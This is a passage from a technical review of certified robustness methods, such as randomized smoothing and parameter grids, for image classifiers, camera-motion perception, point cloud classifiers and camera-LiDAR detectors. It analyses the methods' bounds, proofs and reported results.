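|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73% | 62% | 54% | 40% |
| Trained on cleaned pictures | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% |
| Trained on the hardest noise | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

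The rotation classifier's benign accuracy at this σ was 46.2%. The test used only 100 pictures, so the 79% is uncertain by about eight points either way, but the improvement is much larger than that. The denoiser accounts for only part of the improvement, because the classifier is also newer and larger than the ResNet-50 of 2021.

These certificates cover ℓ2 balls around upright pictures, so they do not directly show how many rotation certificates a denoiser would add. In the 2021 experiment, about two thirds of the correctly classified ImageNet pictures received a rotation certificate. If 79% of pictures were classified correctly and the same share of those received a certificate, certified accuracy would be about 52% instead of 30.4%. This projection is rough because the denoiser would have to clean tilted pictures with black corners, which differ from ordinary photographs, and a single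 angle with a small radius is enough to lose the certificate.

Newer classifiers may handle the rotations themselves better. Wang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks with rotations of up to 20° combined with shifts and scaling. The best, a large BEiT network, kept 65.6% accuracy, against 54.2% for a ResNet-101. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a smaller BEiT network.

The main obstacle is computing time. The ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters, about twenty times as many as a ResNet-50, and it would have to process every noisy copy at every grid point.

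There is much less to gain on CIFAR-10, where the rotation certificates use σ = 0.05 and smoothing lowers benign accuracy by only about six points. Denoisers are also weakest at small radii. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, the best method without a denoiser certifies 74.9% of images at radius 0.25, while their own method certifies 69.6%. Their method leads only at radii of 0.75 and above.

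Another approach uses a different σ for each picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with denoisers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reports strong results at small and large radii for modest extra computation. This would suit rotation, because pictures with a small covering error need little noise. But a deployed classifier would have to choose σ based on the rotated picture it receives. Earlier work cited by Niazi and colleagues shows that input-dependent noise can invalidate certificates unless it changes slowly from one input to the next.

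Niazi and colleagues change the shape of the noise instead. They find the 500 training pictures nearest to the input and add noise mainly along the directions in which those pictures differ. For recognising smiles in photographs of faces, this kept certified accuracy at 92% with σ = 0.5, while equal noise on every pixel reduced it to 45%. The comparison gives their method an advantage, because they did not train the network on noisy pictures, and because their σ multiplies the spread of similar pictures, which makes the noise weaker at the same σ.

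Their certificates also do not fit the grid theorem as it stands. The certified region extends only along the directions found in the training data, and rotating a picture from 10° to 11° may move it in a different direction. The noise also depends on the test picture, so the certificate at each grid point would apply to a different smoothed classifier, but the theorem requires the same one at every angle.

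## Certifying against a camera that turns or moves along one axis

Turning a flat photograph moves each pixel along a known circle, so a program can compute the new picture from the old one. A moving camera is harder to model, because near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. Five researchers address this in two papers by rendering every view from a dense, coloured point cloud. In the first, *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) add noise to the camera's pose and need no grid. In the second, Hu and colleagues (2024) use pixel noise and the grid theorem, mainly to render fewer views.

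### How the camera's pose determines the picture

A camera's pose is its position and orientation, six numbers in all. Let P = (X, Y, Z) be a point's coordinates as seen from the camera's starting pose, with X pointing right, Y down and Z forwards. If the camera moves by t and turns by a rotation R, the point's coordinates from the new pose are

(X′, Y′, Z′) = R⁻¹(P − t),

and the point appears in the picture at

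column = f · X′/Z′ + c₁, row = f · Y′/Z′ + c₂.

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the picture. Dividing by the depth Z′ makes distant objects appear smaller. The renderer rounds both pixel coordinates down to whole numbers. When several points fall into the same pixel, it uses the colour of the point with the smallest depth, because that point hides the others.

A one-axis motion changes only one of the six numbers. The table gives the point's new position relative to the centre of the picture.

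| Motion | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways by t | f(X − t)/Z | fY/Z |
| Vertical by t | fX/Z | f(Y − t)/Z |
| Forwards by t | fX/(Z − t) | fY/(Z − t) |
| Roll by θ | f(X cos θ + Y sin θ)/Z | f(Y cos θ − X sin θ)/Z |
| Pitch by θ | fX/(Z cos θ − Y sin θ) | f(Y cos θ + Z sin θ)/(Z cos θ − Y sin θ) |
| Yaw by θ | f(X cos θ − Z sin θ)/(Z cos θ + X sin θ) | fY/(Z cos θ + X sin θ) |

Roll rotates the camera about its viewing direction, pitch turns it up or down, and yaw turns it left or right. The row formula for roll has a plus sign in the 2022 appendix, but the minus sign shown here follows from the paper's general formula.

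When the camera turns without moving, each point's shift depends only on where it appears in the picture, but when the camera moves, the shift also depends on depth. With a focal length of 386 pixels, sliding the camera 50 mm sideways shifts an object 2.8 m away by about 7 pixels and a wall 5.8 m away by about 3, so the object covers a different part of the wall.

### The MetaRoom dataset

Both papers use MetaRoom, a set of simulated indoor scenes that the team built for the 2022 study. Each scene has one of 20 household objects, such as an apple, a laptop or a wine glass, on a small table in the middle of a room. The classifier has to name the object. The point cloud covers the whole room with points 2.5 mm apart. Most surfaces are rough and non-reflective, so a point on them has the same colour from every direction.

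The test camera is 2.8 m from the centre and views each object from six directions, producing 120 test images of 160 × 90 pixels. Each image accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. To discourage memorisation, training poses differ from every test pose by at least 15° in some angle. Hu, Liu and colleagues explain in *camera motion smoothing*, their code and data release, that the training images come directly from the simulator, while the test images are projections of the point cloud.

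MetaRoom is also a benchmark for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a simplified version with images of 32 × 56 pixels and very small forward movements or yaw angles.

### Noise on the pose

Suppose the camera makes a movement (R₁, t₁) and then a second movement (R₂, t₂), measured from its new pose. If P₂ is a point's position seen from the final pose, its position seen from the starting pose is

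P₀ = R₁R₂P₂ + (R₁t₂ + t₁).

The two movements therefore equal a single movement with rotation R₁R₂ and shift R₁t₂ + t₁. The renderer draws the final view from the point cloud, not from the intermediate picture, so it avoids the composition error that arises when a photograph is turned by 15° twice.

Two turns or two shifts along a single axis combine by addition. Noise on the pose therefore gives a certificate directly in millimetres or degrees, by the same formula that Fischer and colleagues use for noise on the angle.

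Hu and colleagues also state a theorem for a rotation about a fixed axis combined with shifts in any direction, but its proof contains an error. It adds the two shifts, which is correct only if R₁t₂ = t₂, meaning the second shift is along the rotation axis. A camera that turns left by 90° and then moves a metre forwards ends up in a different place from one that moves first and then turns. The error doesn't affect the one-axis results, which are the only ones the paper reports.

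For each motion, the researchers trained a separate classifier on images with random movements of that kind. They certified each test image with 1,000 random views at 99% confidence, and set σ equal to the range they wanted to cover. A certificate then requires pA above 84.1%, which at this confidence level takes about 870 agreeing views out of 1,000. The table gives results for a ResNet-50. The "attacked" column shows accuracy against the worst of 100 poses spread over the range.

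| Motion | Range | Benign | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | ±100 mm | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±50 mm | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Vertical | ±50 mm | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

The certificates are tight. For forward motion, only one of 120 images survived the attack without a certificate, and the largest such gap in the table is 11 images. Training on moved views raises certified accuracy considerably. Without it, the same network reached only 55.8% for forward motion.

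The main drawback is that the smoothed classifier needs views from many nearby poses during use as well as certification. A robot must either shake its camera to get these views or render them from a point cloud of its surroundings. Even the certification runs used a thinned cloud, with points about 13 mm apart, to save time. One pixel covers only about 7 mm at the object's distance, so views from the thinned cloud may differ from those of the full one.

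The researchers also tried smoothing on a real robot arm, using ten camera poses per prediction and providing no certificates. On the 114 test poses, smoothing increased the number of images classified correctly under camera movement by at most four on any axis.

Two other approaches avoid sampling error. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* proposes deterministic guarantees for camera motion. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks on views of mostly flat scenes.

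### Noise on the pixels

The 2024 method places grid points along the axis of motion, renders one picture at each pose and uses pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 ball around it. In operation, the smoothed classifier needs only the camera's picture, to which it adds noise. This is a major practical advantage over adding noise to the pose.

The method still needs a bound on the covering error M. The Lipschitz constant that Li and colleagues use for rotated photographs does not exist here, because a pixel's colour stays constant while the same point is nearest in that pixel, then jumps when that point leaves or a nearer one enters.

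Hu and colleagues derive a spacing rule from this behaviour. For each point and pixel, they define a visibility set, which contains the camera poses at which the pixel shows that point. If every visibility set is a single interval and the grid spacing is no longer than the shortest of them, then between two neighbouring grid poses a pixel can show only the colours it has at those two poses. If it showed a third point in between, that point's whole visibility interval would fit inside the gap and be shorter than the spacing, which contradicts the assumption.

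Let a and b be the pictures at two neighbouring grid poses, and v the picture at any pose between them. Every value in v equals the corresponding value in a or in b. Each value therefore contributes (a − b)² to exactly one of the two squared distances and nothing to the other, so

‖v − a‖² + ‖v − b‖² = ‖a − b‖².

The smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum. The distance from v to the nearer grid picture is therefore at most √(½‖a − b‖²), or about 0.71 times the distance between the grid pictures. The covering error is at most the largest such value:

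M ≤ max over i of √(½ ‖φ(x, αᵢ) − φ(x, αᵢ₊₁)‖²).

The certificate requires the right-hand side to be smaller than the smallest certified radius. The factor ½ cannot be improved in general, because if half of the total squared change happens before some pose and half after it, the picture at that pose is ‖a − b‖/√2 (about 0.71‖a − b‖) from both ends.

The bound is loose, however, when very few pixels change in a gap. Suppose only one pixel changes between two grid poses, switching from black to white. Every picture in between is identical to one of the grid pictures, so the true covering error is zero. But the pixel's three colour values each change by 1, so ‖a − b‖ = √3 ≈ 1.73 and the bound is 1.22. A finer grid can't reduce the bound, because the whole jump still falls within one gap. With σ = 0.5, the classifier then needs a class probability above 99.3% at every grid pose.

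This may explain why small σ works so badly in the experiments. The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 without a denoiser.

| σ | Forwards, ±10 mm | Sideways, ±5 mm | Vertical, ±5 mm | Roll, ±0.7° | Pitch, ±0.25° | Yaw, ±0.25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 22.3% | 19.2% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 14.2% | 15.0% |
| 0.75 | 14.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 10.8% |

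With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is only about 0.8 even when the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label. Neighbouring grid pictures may then differ by at most 1.1, less than the change from switching one pixel from black to white. Forward motion is the exception, probably because it hardly moves the middle of the picture. Some of the other figures are uncertain, since a second table in the paper gives 18.3% instead of 14.2% for pitch at σ = 0.5.

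### A point that disappears and returns

The lemma behind the spacing rule measures each visibility set from the first pose at which the point is visible to the last, ignoring any gaps. The proof then treats the set as a single interval. The lemma does not require this, so the step can fail when the set has gaps.

Suppose a camera slides 10 mm sideways past two dark slats in front of a white wall. One point on the wall projects to the same pixel throughout. A point on the first slat hides it from 2 mm to 5 mm of travel, and a point on the second slat hides it from 5.1 mm to 8 mm. For the 0.1 mm of travel in between, the pixel turns white.

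| Point | Poses at which the pixel shows it | Length as the lemma measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0–2, 5–5.1 and 8–10 mm | 10 mm |
| First slat | 2–5 mm | 3 mm |
| Second slat | 5.1–8 mm | 2.9 mm |

The shortest length is 2.9 mm, so a grid with a pose every 2 mm satisfies the condition. The pixel is dark at 4 mm and 6 mm but white at 5.05 mm. The lemma implies that it is dark everywhere between 4 mm and 6 mm, so the bound includes no change for this pixel, although each of its colour values at 5.05 mm differs by 1 from its value in both grid pictures. If the wall point were visible only between the slats, its length would be 0.1 mm and the 2 mm grid would not satisfy the condition.

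The problem mainly affects cameras that move rather than turn. It arises when a near point enters and leaves a pixel while a point behind it stays there, which requires the near point to move faster across the image. When the camera turns about its own centre, points in the same pixel move at almost the same speed, whatever their depth. When the camera moves, the risk is still small in the ±10 mm experiments. Objects in MetaRoom are far enough away that no point travels a full pixel over that range, so a near point could enter and leave a pixel only by cutting across its corner. At ±100 mm, some points cross several pixels.

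The bound can be repaired by replacing (a − b)², for each pixel value and each gap, with the largest (u − a)² + (u − b)² over all values u that the pixel shows anywhere in the gap. Half the sum of these terms still bounds the squared distance to the nearer grid picture. If only the two end values occur, this is the original formula. In the slat example, each colour value contributes ½(1 + 1) = 1, which is correct. This version needs no condition on the spacing and uses the visibility sets that the original rule already requires.

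### Spacing from speeds, and from a single frame

Visibility intervals are hard to compute directly, so a second version of the method uses the points' positions in the picture. If a point travels a distance d across the picture while it is visible in a pixel, and its speed never exceeds L pixels per unit of camera motion, the visibility interval is at least d/L long. This version sets the spacing to the smallest d/L over all points and pixels. Distance here means the larger of the horizontal and vertical changes in position, and the proof assumes that the point never reverses direction.

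For example, moving the camera sideways shifts an object 2.8 m away by 0.138 pixels in the image per millimetre. If one of the object's points is visible for 0.001 pixels of travel, it stays visible for at least 0.001/0.138 ≈ 0.007 mm of camera movement.

In general, d/L underestimates the interval, so it requires more grid poses. For sideways motion, however, each point moves at the constant speed f/Z, so d/L equals the interval exactly and the two rules should need the same number of poses. But Hu and colleagues report 3,100 for the first rule and 5,000 for the second, probably because their implementation is more conservative than the formula.

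The third version needs only a single-frame point cloud, such as one from a depth camera. This cloud lacks the points hidden in that frame, so the method assumes that at every pose in the range, each missing point appears within δ pixels of a known point that is no farther from the camera.

Under this assumption, a missing point cannot move much faster than the known ones. The speed limit rises from L to L + C, where C depends on the motion. It is zero for sideways and vertical motion, because a point farther away moves more slowly. For forward motion it is δ divided by the smallest depth that a known point can have. The visible travel of a missing point may also be up to 2δ shorter than that of the known points. The spacing becomes

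(smallest d − 2δ)/(largest L + C).

A usable spacing exists only if every known point travels more than 2δ while visible in a pixel. In a room like MetaRoom, moving the camera 5 mm sideways uncovers a strip about a third of a pixel wide on the wall beside the object. Missing points in the middle of that strip are about a sixth of a pixel from any known point, so 2δ has to be at least a third of a pixel. But some known points only cut across the corner of a pixel, or disappear behind a nearer point almost immediately, so the strict rule probably allows no spacing in such a scene.

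The single frame also determines only the grid spacing. Certification still requires the actual image at every grid pose, and these images have to come from a moving camera or a more complete point cloud.

### What the 80% means

The published abstract of Hu and colleagues reports "approximately 80% certified accuracy" with only 30% of the rendered views. The 80% is relative to the result of camera motion smoothing, the 2022 method, and is not the share of images that received a correct certificate. For motion of up to 10 mm forward or backward, Hu and colleagues' 2024 method certified 39.2% of the images and the 2022 method certified 49.1%, a ratio of 79.8%.

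| Method | Rendered views per image | Certified without denoiser | Certified with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 10,000 | 49.1% | – |
| Grid, full point cloud | 3,500 | 22.3% | 39.2% |
| Grid, speed limit | 5,100 | 22.3% | 39.2% |
| Grid, single frame | 5,900 | 23.1% | 40.0% |

The 39.2% also depends on a diffusion denoiser. Without it, the grid method certifies 22.3%, which is 45% of the baseline. At ±20 mm, the version with the denoiser certifies 30.0% and the baseline 47.5%, so the ratio falls to 63%. The single-frame version has slightly higher certified accuracy than the others because it uses more grid poses, so neighbouring pictures differ less.

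The baseline is surprisingly weak. In 2024 it certified 49.1% of images at ±10 mm, whereas in 2022 the same method certified 81.7% at ±100 mm. The difference probably comes from the base classifier. In 2022, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each motion on clean pictures. In 2024, they trained a single classifier on all six motions with pixel noise, and used it for the baseline too to keep the comparison fair. But pose smoothing adds no pixel noise, so the baseline applies a network trained on noisy pictures to clean ones.

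Doubling the range from ±10 mm to ±20 mm lowers the baseline's certified accuracy by only two images out of 120, which supports this explanation. Most of the missing certificates are therefore not due to the size of the movement, and the classifier was probably already wrong or uncertain near the starting pose.

The baseline that Hu and colleagues describe as an upper bound does not limit what pixel noise can certify. The two methods smooth the base classifier with different noise, so they produce different smoothed classifiers, and either could be more robust. Pose smoothing can also do better than the baseline, as the 2022 results show.

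The gap between the two papers is clearer at equal ranges. For forward motion of ±100 mm, the 2022 paper certified 81.7% using pose noise, while the 2024 paper certified 14.2% using pixel noise without a denoiser. For yaw of ±2.5°, the figures are 96.7% and 5.8%. The classifiers and their training differ, so the smoothing method does not account for the whole gap.

Most of the loss comes from the noise, before the camera moves. With σ = 0.75 and no denoiser, the pixel-smoothed classifier recognises only 30.8% of the objects from the starting pose. It classifies 28.3% correctly at all 100 poses tried within ±10 mm, and the method certifies 14.0%, about half of those. The denoiser helps so much because it targets the errors caused by noise.

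### Fewer views but more classifications

The number of rendered views is a reasonable measure of effort if each view requires moving a real camera, but a poor measure of total computation. Pose smoothing classifies each of its 10,000 views once. The grid method renders 3,500 views but classifies up to 10,000 noisy copies of each, so it can require up to 35 million network evaluations per image, 3,500 times as many as pose smoothing.

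The reported times nevertheless favour the grid method.

| Method | Forwards, ±10 mm | Yaw, ±0.25° |
|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 2,086 s | 2,035 s |
| Grid, full point cloud | 173 s | 236 s |
| Grid, speed limit | 280 s | 399 s |
| Grid, single frame | 480 s | 609 s |

These averages cannot include the full computation for every image. Classifying 35 million copies in 173 seconds would take about 200,000 network evaluations per second, more than a ResNet-50 can do on the A6000 graphics card the researchers used. Images that fail at an early grid pose probably lower the average, since more than three quarters receive no certificate.

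The times may also exclude rendering. Pose smoothing takes about 0.2 seconds per view, and at that rate rendering 3,500 views would take about 12 minutes. Hu and colleagues point out that the grid views can be rendered in advance, once per scene. This saves time when certifying several classifiers on the same scenes, but a single certification run still requires the full rendering time.

The timing table also lists only the versions without a denoiser. Reaching 80% requires a denoiser, which adds a lot of computation, so the short certification times don't apply to the version that reaches 80%.

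### How many grid poses are enough

The frame counts do not follow the theorem exactly. The theorem bases the spacing between views on the shortest visibility interval over all points and pixels, which can be extremely short if a single point cuts across a pixel's corner. Hu and colleagues instead choose a spacing short enough for over 99% of the pixels, then average the resulting number of views over all images.

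With 3,500 poses between −10 mm and 10 mm, neighbouring poses are only 0.006 mm apart, and no point in the picture moves by more than about 0.0002 pixels between them. But up to 1% of the pixels, or 144 in a picture of 160 × 90, may still show a colour between two grid poses that they show at neither. In the worst case, 144 pixels switching between black and white at once would add about 21 to the ℓ2 distance, far more than the certified radius. Neighbouring points usually have similar colours, so the real error is likely to be much smaller, but the theorem does not bound it. The averaging is also a problem, because some images need more poses than the average.

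The table gives the certified accuracy of a fixed classifier, a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and no denoiser, for different numbers of grid poses.

| Grid poses | Yaw, ±0.25° | Forwards, ±10 mm | Forwards, ±20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| 2,000 | 11.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| 3,000 | 14.2% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| 4,000 | 14.2% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| 5,000 | 15.0% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| 6,000 | 15.0% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
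| 7,000 | 15.0% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The relaxed 99% rule requires 3,400 poses for yaw and 3,500 for forward motion of ±10 mm, so only the entries with 4,000 or more poses in those two columns satisfy it. Forward motion of ±20 mm needs about 7,000 poses to keep the same spacing, so only the last entry in that column satisfies the rule. The paper does not show that any entry satisfies the theorem's strict condition for every image.

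The entries with too few poses give the share of images for which neighbouring grid pictures differed little enough. They are not certified accuracies in the full sense, because without the spacing condition this difference does not limit what happens at the poses in between. With the repaired bound, every row could be a valid certificate, although the coarser grids would probably certify fewer images than the table reports.

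Hu and colleagues find that certified accuracy levels off at larger numbers of poses, which they take as consistent with their lemma. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would also level off once neighbouring pictures differed too little to matter, even if some pixel briefly showed a third colour at a pose in between.

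## Certifying point cloud classifiers and camera-LiDAR detectors

Rotating a point cloud gives each point three new coordinates. These do not have to land on a pixel grid, so there is no interpolation and no composition error. Noise on the angle alone therefore gives a valid certificate for point clouds, though not for photographs. Detectors for self-driving cars are harder to certify because they combine a LiDAR scan with a camera image and return a car's position instead of a class. Certificates for these detectors again use a parameter grid.

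### Three classes of transformation

Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, sort transformations of point clouds by what happens when one follows another.

- Two additive transformations in a row equal a single one with the summed parameter. Rotation about a fixed axis is additive, and so is twisting, which turns each point by an angle proportional to its height.
- Two composable transformations in a row equal a single one of the same kind, but its parameter need not be the sum. Rotations about arbitrary axes belong here. A turn of 10° about one axis and then 10° about an axis at right angles to it equals one turn of about 14.1° about a third axis.
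- Two indirectly composable transformations in a row may not equal any single one. An example is tapering, which multiplies a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, where z is its height. Two tapers with θ = 0.1 have the effect of θ = 0.208 on a point at height 0.8, but of θ = 0.204 on a point at height 0.4.

Each class contains the one before it. Composable and indirectly composable transformations are what Li and colleagues call resolvable and differentially resolvable.

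### A fixed axis needs only noise on the angle

A rotation by θ about the vertical axis moves the point (x, y, z) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z).

Apart from rounding, applying two such rotations in turn is the same as applying one rotation by the sum of their angles. Fischer and colleagues' theorem therefore applies without the inner layer of smoothing and gives a certified radius in degrees, without a grid or covering error. Chu and colleagues compute this radius from 1,000 random rotations per object at 99.9% confidence.

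Exact composition also solves the problem of inputs that arrive already rotated, because turning the received cloud back by the attacker's angle restores the original. If the received cloud has a certified radius of 30° and the attacker turned it by at most 30°, the classifier gives the original the same class.

Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the radius is at most 2.46 times the standard deviation σ of the angle noise, so covering ±180° requires σ of at least 73°. Drawing the angle uniformly from all 360° would be a simpler way to cover the full circle. Rotating the object first would not change the distribution of the resulting angles, so the class probabilities would be the same for every rotation, however low pA is.

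Shifts along an axis need no certificate in this setting. The standard preprocessing centres each cloud, which cancels any shift of the whole object, and scales it to fit a ball of radius 1.

### Tapers and free rotations still need a grid

For tapering, Chu and colleagues use the grid theorem, with Gaussian noise on every coordinate and K + 1 equally spaced grid points from −t to t. Increasing θ by one unit moves a point by its height times its distance from the vertical axis. Inside a ball of radius 1 this product is at most ½, so a cloud of N points moves by at most √N/2 per unit of θ. Since no taper in the range is farther than t/K from a grid point,

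M ≤ t√N/(2K).

For 64 points and tapers up to 0.5, 21 grid points limit the covering error M to 0.1. This bound holds for every cloud inside the ball, whereas Li and colleagues have to measure the error for each photograph separately.

Rotations about arbitrary axes are composable, but Chu and colleagues found the distribution of the combined noise too complicated to certify directly, so they use a grid of axes and angles. A rotation by a small angle ω, in radians, moves the whole cloud by at most ω‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 norm of all its coordinates taken together. With K steps in the angle, their scheme uses about 4πK³ rotations and limits M to roughly β‖x‖/K for rotations of up to β.

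For 64 points, ‖x‖ is at most 8. Limiting M to 0.1 for rotations of up to 10° then requires K = 14, or about 34,000 rotations. With up to 10,000 noisy copies for each, this takes up to about 340 million network evaluations, compared with 1,000 for a fixed axis. Any combination of transformations that includes a taper also needs a grid, with one dimension per transformation.

### Results on ModelNet40

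Chu and colleagues trained PointNet, a standard point cloud classifier, on randomly transformed clouds from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories. They certified a random subset of the test objects and compared the results with 3DCertify (also called DeepG3D), a deterministic method that bounds the network's outputs with linear functions. The table gives results for rotation about the vertical axis with 64 points per object. "Stable" is the share of objects that provably keep one class over the whole range of angles, whether or not that class is correct.

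| Range | Angle noise, certified accuracy | 3DCertify, certified accuracy | Angle noise, stable | 3DCertify, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| ±180° | 81.3% | – | 95.2% | – |

The lead over 3DCertify is small and partly due to how 3DCertify's results were converted. The original results include only the stable share, so Chu and colleagues calculated the certified accuracy themselves. Their converted figures are all about 0.846 times the stable share, which suggests that they multiplied it by the network's overall accuracy. If that accuracy was 84.6%, 3DCertify's true certified accuracy at ±20° could be between 81.3% and 84.6%. On stable share, which needs no conversion, angle noise leads by a little over two points, but its smoothing certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas 3DCertify's are deterministic.

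The difference is much clearer for larger clouds. At ±3°, 3DCertify's certified accuracy falls from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024, because its linear bounds lose precision in the layers that pool information from all the points. These figures are for 3DCertify without splitting the range into smaller pieces, which might have raised its accuracy. Smoothing reaches 90.5% with 1,024 points, because larger PointNet models classify more accurately. Replacing PointNet with the newer CurveNet raises certified accuracy at ±180° from 81.3% to 85.4%.

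Certified accuracy for rotations about any axis is 78.5% up to 5°, 69.2% up to 10° and 55.5% up to 15°. 3DCertify covers only a related case, three successive rotations of up to 5° each about fixed axes, and certifies 49.6%. Together these make a rotation of at most about 8.8°, so the 69.2% result for rotations up to 10° also applies to them. For tapers up to 0.2, where both the grid and its covering bound matter, certified accuracy is 76.5%, compared with 23.9% for 3DCertify.

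These results do not cover an attacker who moves individual points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) addresses that problem without a grid. The results also assume that rotation moves the points without adding or removing any. A LiDAR scan of a real object shows only the side facing the sensor, so turning the object uncovers some points and hides others.

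Testing without certificates is still common for point clouds. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares classifiers at 36 angles about each of four axes. In an earlier version with 30 objects per angle, the accuracy gap between architectures seemed to depend on the angle, but this pattern disappeared with 300 objects.

### Certifying a detector instead of a classifier

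Huang and colleagues certify detectors that locate the car ahead. A detector returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a box described by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its width, height and length, and one for its heading. In one experiment the car ahead turns by up to 30° either way about the vertical axis, and in the other its distance varies from 10 to 15 metres. The driving simulator CARLA produces the camera image and the LiDAR scan for each position.

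There are two separate guarantees. Certified detection means that the confidence stays at or above 0.8 over the whole range. Certified overlap means that the intersection over union between the predicted box and the true one stays at or above 0.5. Huang and colleagues use this measure, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, so identical boxes score 1.

A few extreme values can move an average a long way, so Huang and colleagues use median smoothing, which other researchers had developed for object detectors in 2020. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input, sorts the scores and returns the middle one. It does the same for each of the seven box coordinates separately, so the final box combines seven medians and may not match any box the detector returned.

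### How two covering errors combine

Camera pixels and LiDAR coordinates have different units, so the method allows a different noise level for each: σx for the image and σp for the scan. It also has two covering errors, Mx and Mp. Dividing each by its noise level puts them on a common scale, and they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

s = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²).

The median anywhere in the range is then at least as high as a lower percentile at some grid point. For the median, this shifted percentile is

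q = Φ(−s).

Suppose Mx = 0.15, Mp = 0.20 and both noise levels are 0.25. The two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, so s = 1 and q = 15.9%. If at least 84.1% of the noisy copies score 0.8 or more at every grid point, the median score is at least 0.8 everywhere between grid points.

The reason is the same as for classifiers. Let c be the score such that 15.9% of the noisy copies at a grid point score c or less. Moving to a nearby position can raise Φ⁻¹ of that share by at most s, from −1 to 0, so at most half the copies there score c or less, and their median score is at least c.

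The proof requires a single grid point that is close to the current position for both sensors. Mx and Mp are defined using the nearest grid point for each sensor separately, and these points could differ. The certificates avoid this problem because Huang and colleagues measure both errors across a whole grid cell from the same end of the cell. Their theorem uses the largest errors in the whole range, but their pseudocode is less strict and computes s separately for each cell.

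The number of noisy copies limits how large s can be. With 1,000 copies and the 5% error probability divided among 600 cells, even the lowest score is a valid bound only if s is at most 2.35. With both noise levels at 0.25, √(Mx² + Mp²) therefore cannot exceed 0.59. Allowing for sampling error also lowers the bound in the example with s = 1, from the 159th lowest of the 1,000 scores to roughly the 116th.

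The pseudocode for this step appears to use one symbol for both the error probability and the confidence level. Following it literally would select a score above the 15.9th percentile, which would not be a valid lower bound. The certificates are sound only if the implementation searches the other end of the distribution.

### Bounding the overlap

Shifting the percentile in both directions gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven coordinates. Huang and colleagues then look for the worst box that fits within these limits. They treat height separately from the ground plan:

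1. Find the smallest vertical overlap with the true box that the limits allow.
2. On the ground plan, take the smallest allowed box and draw an outline around every position and heading it could have.
3. Subtract the part of this outline that lies outside the true box from the area of the smallest box. The result is a lower limit on the shared area.
4. Multiply by the vertical overlap to get the shared volume, and divide by an upper limit on the combined volume, which comes from the same steps with the largest allowed box.

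Step 3 gives a valid but loose lower bound on the overlap, because it counts the box as sticking out on every side at once. Suppose the true car is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but may lie up to 0.7 m too far forwards or backwards. The worst actual overlap is 6.6/9.4 ≈ 0.70. The outline covering all these positions is 5.4 m long and extends 0.7 m beyond the car at both ends, an extra area of 2.8 m². The method therefore counts only 8 − 2.8 = 5.2 m² as shared, giving an overlap of 5.2/10.8 ≈ 0.48. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the box gets no certificate even though it passes at every position.

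In this example, the method tolerates a position error of 0.67 m, half the 1.33 m at which the overlap falls to 0.5. Uncertainty in the other coordinates widens the gap.

### An assumption in place of a Lipschitz bound

The covering errors depend on how much the images and LiDAR scans vary within each cell, for example between 10.0° and 10.1°. Huang and colleagues assume that in a small enough cell, no two images differ by more than the images at its two ends, and that the same holds for the LiDAR scans. Under this assumption, which they call the fine partition assumption, a program can find each covering error by measuring a few distances.

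The assumption is plausible where the image changes smoothly. Over a tiny range of angles, a smooth curve through the space of images is nearly straight, so its ends are the two points farthest apart. The assumption can fail when something changes abruptly. Suppose a reflection on the windscreen lights up one pixel between 10.03° and 10.06° and is gone at 10.1°, so that it appears in neither of the images at the ends of the range. If the pixel turns from black to white, the image changes by √3 ≈ 1.73, or 6.9 standard deviations at σx = 0.25.

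Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to prove and test it by experiment. They picked random intervals of 0.06° for rotation and 0.07 m for distance, and compared images at random pairs of positions inside them. The distance between the two ends was always larger than the distance between the random pairs. The check has several gaps:

- It compares only images, although the assumption also covers LiDAR scans.
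- The images come from six places in the simulated town, all with buildings and without pedestrians.
- The certificates for rotation use cells of 0.1°, wider than the intervals in the test. The cells for distance, at 0.01 m, are well within the tested width.
- Random pairs can easily miss a change that lasts for only a small part of the interval.

The mismatch in cell width probably matters least. When Huang and colleagues split ±10° into 600 cells, each 0.033° wide, the certified shares in that range did not change.

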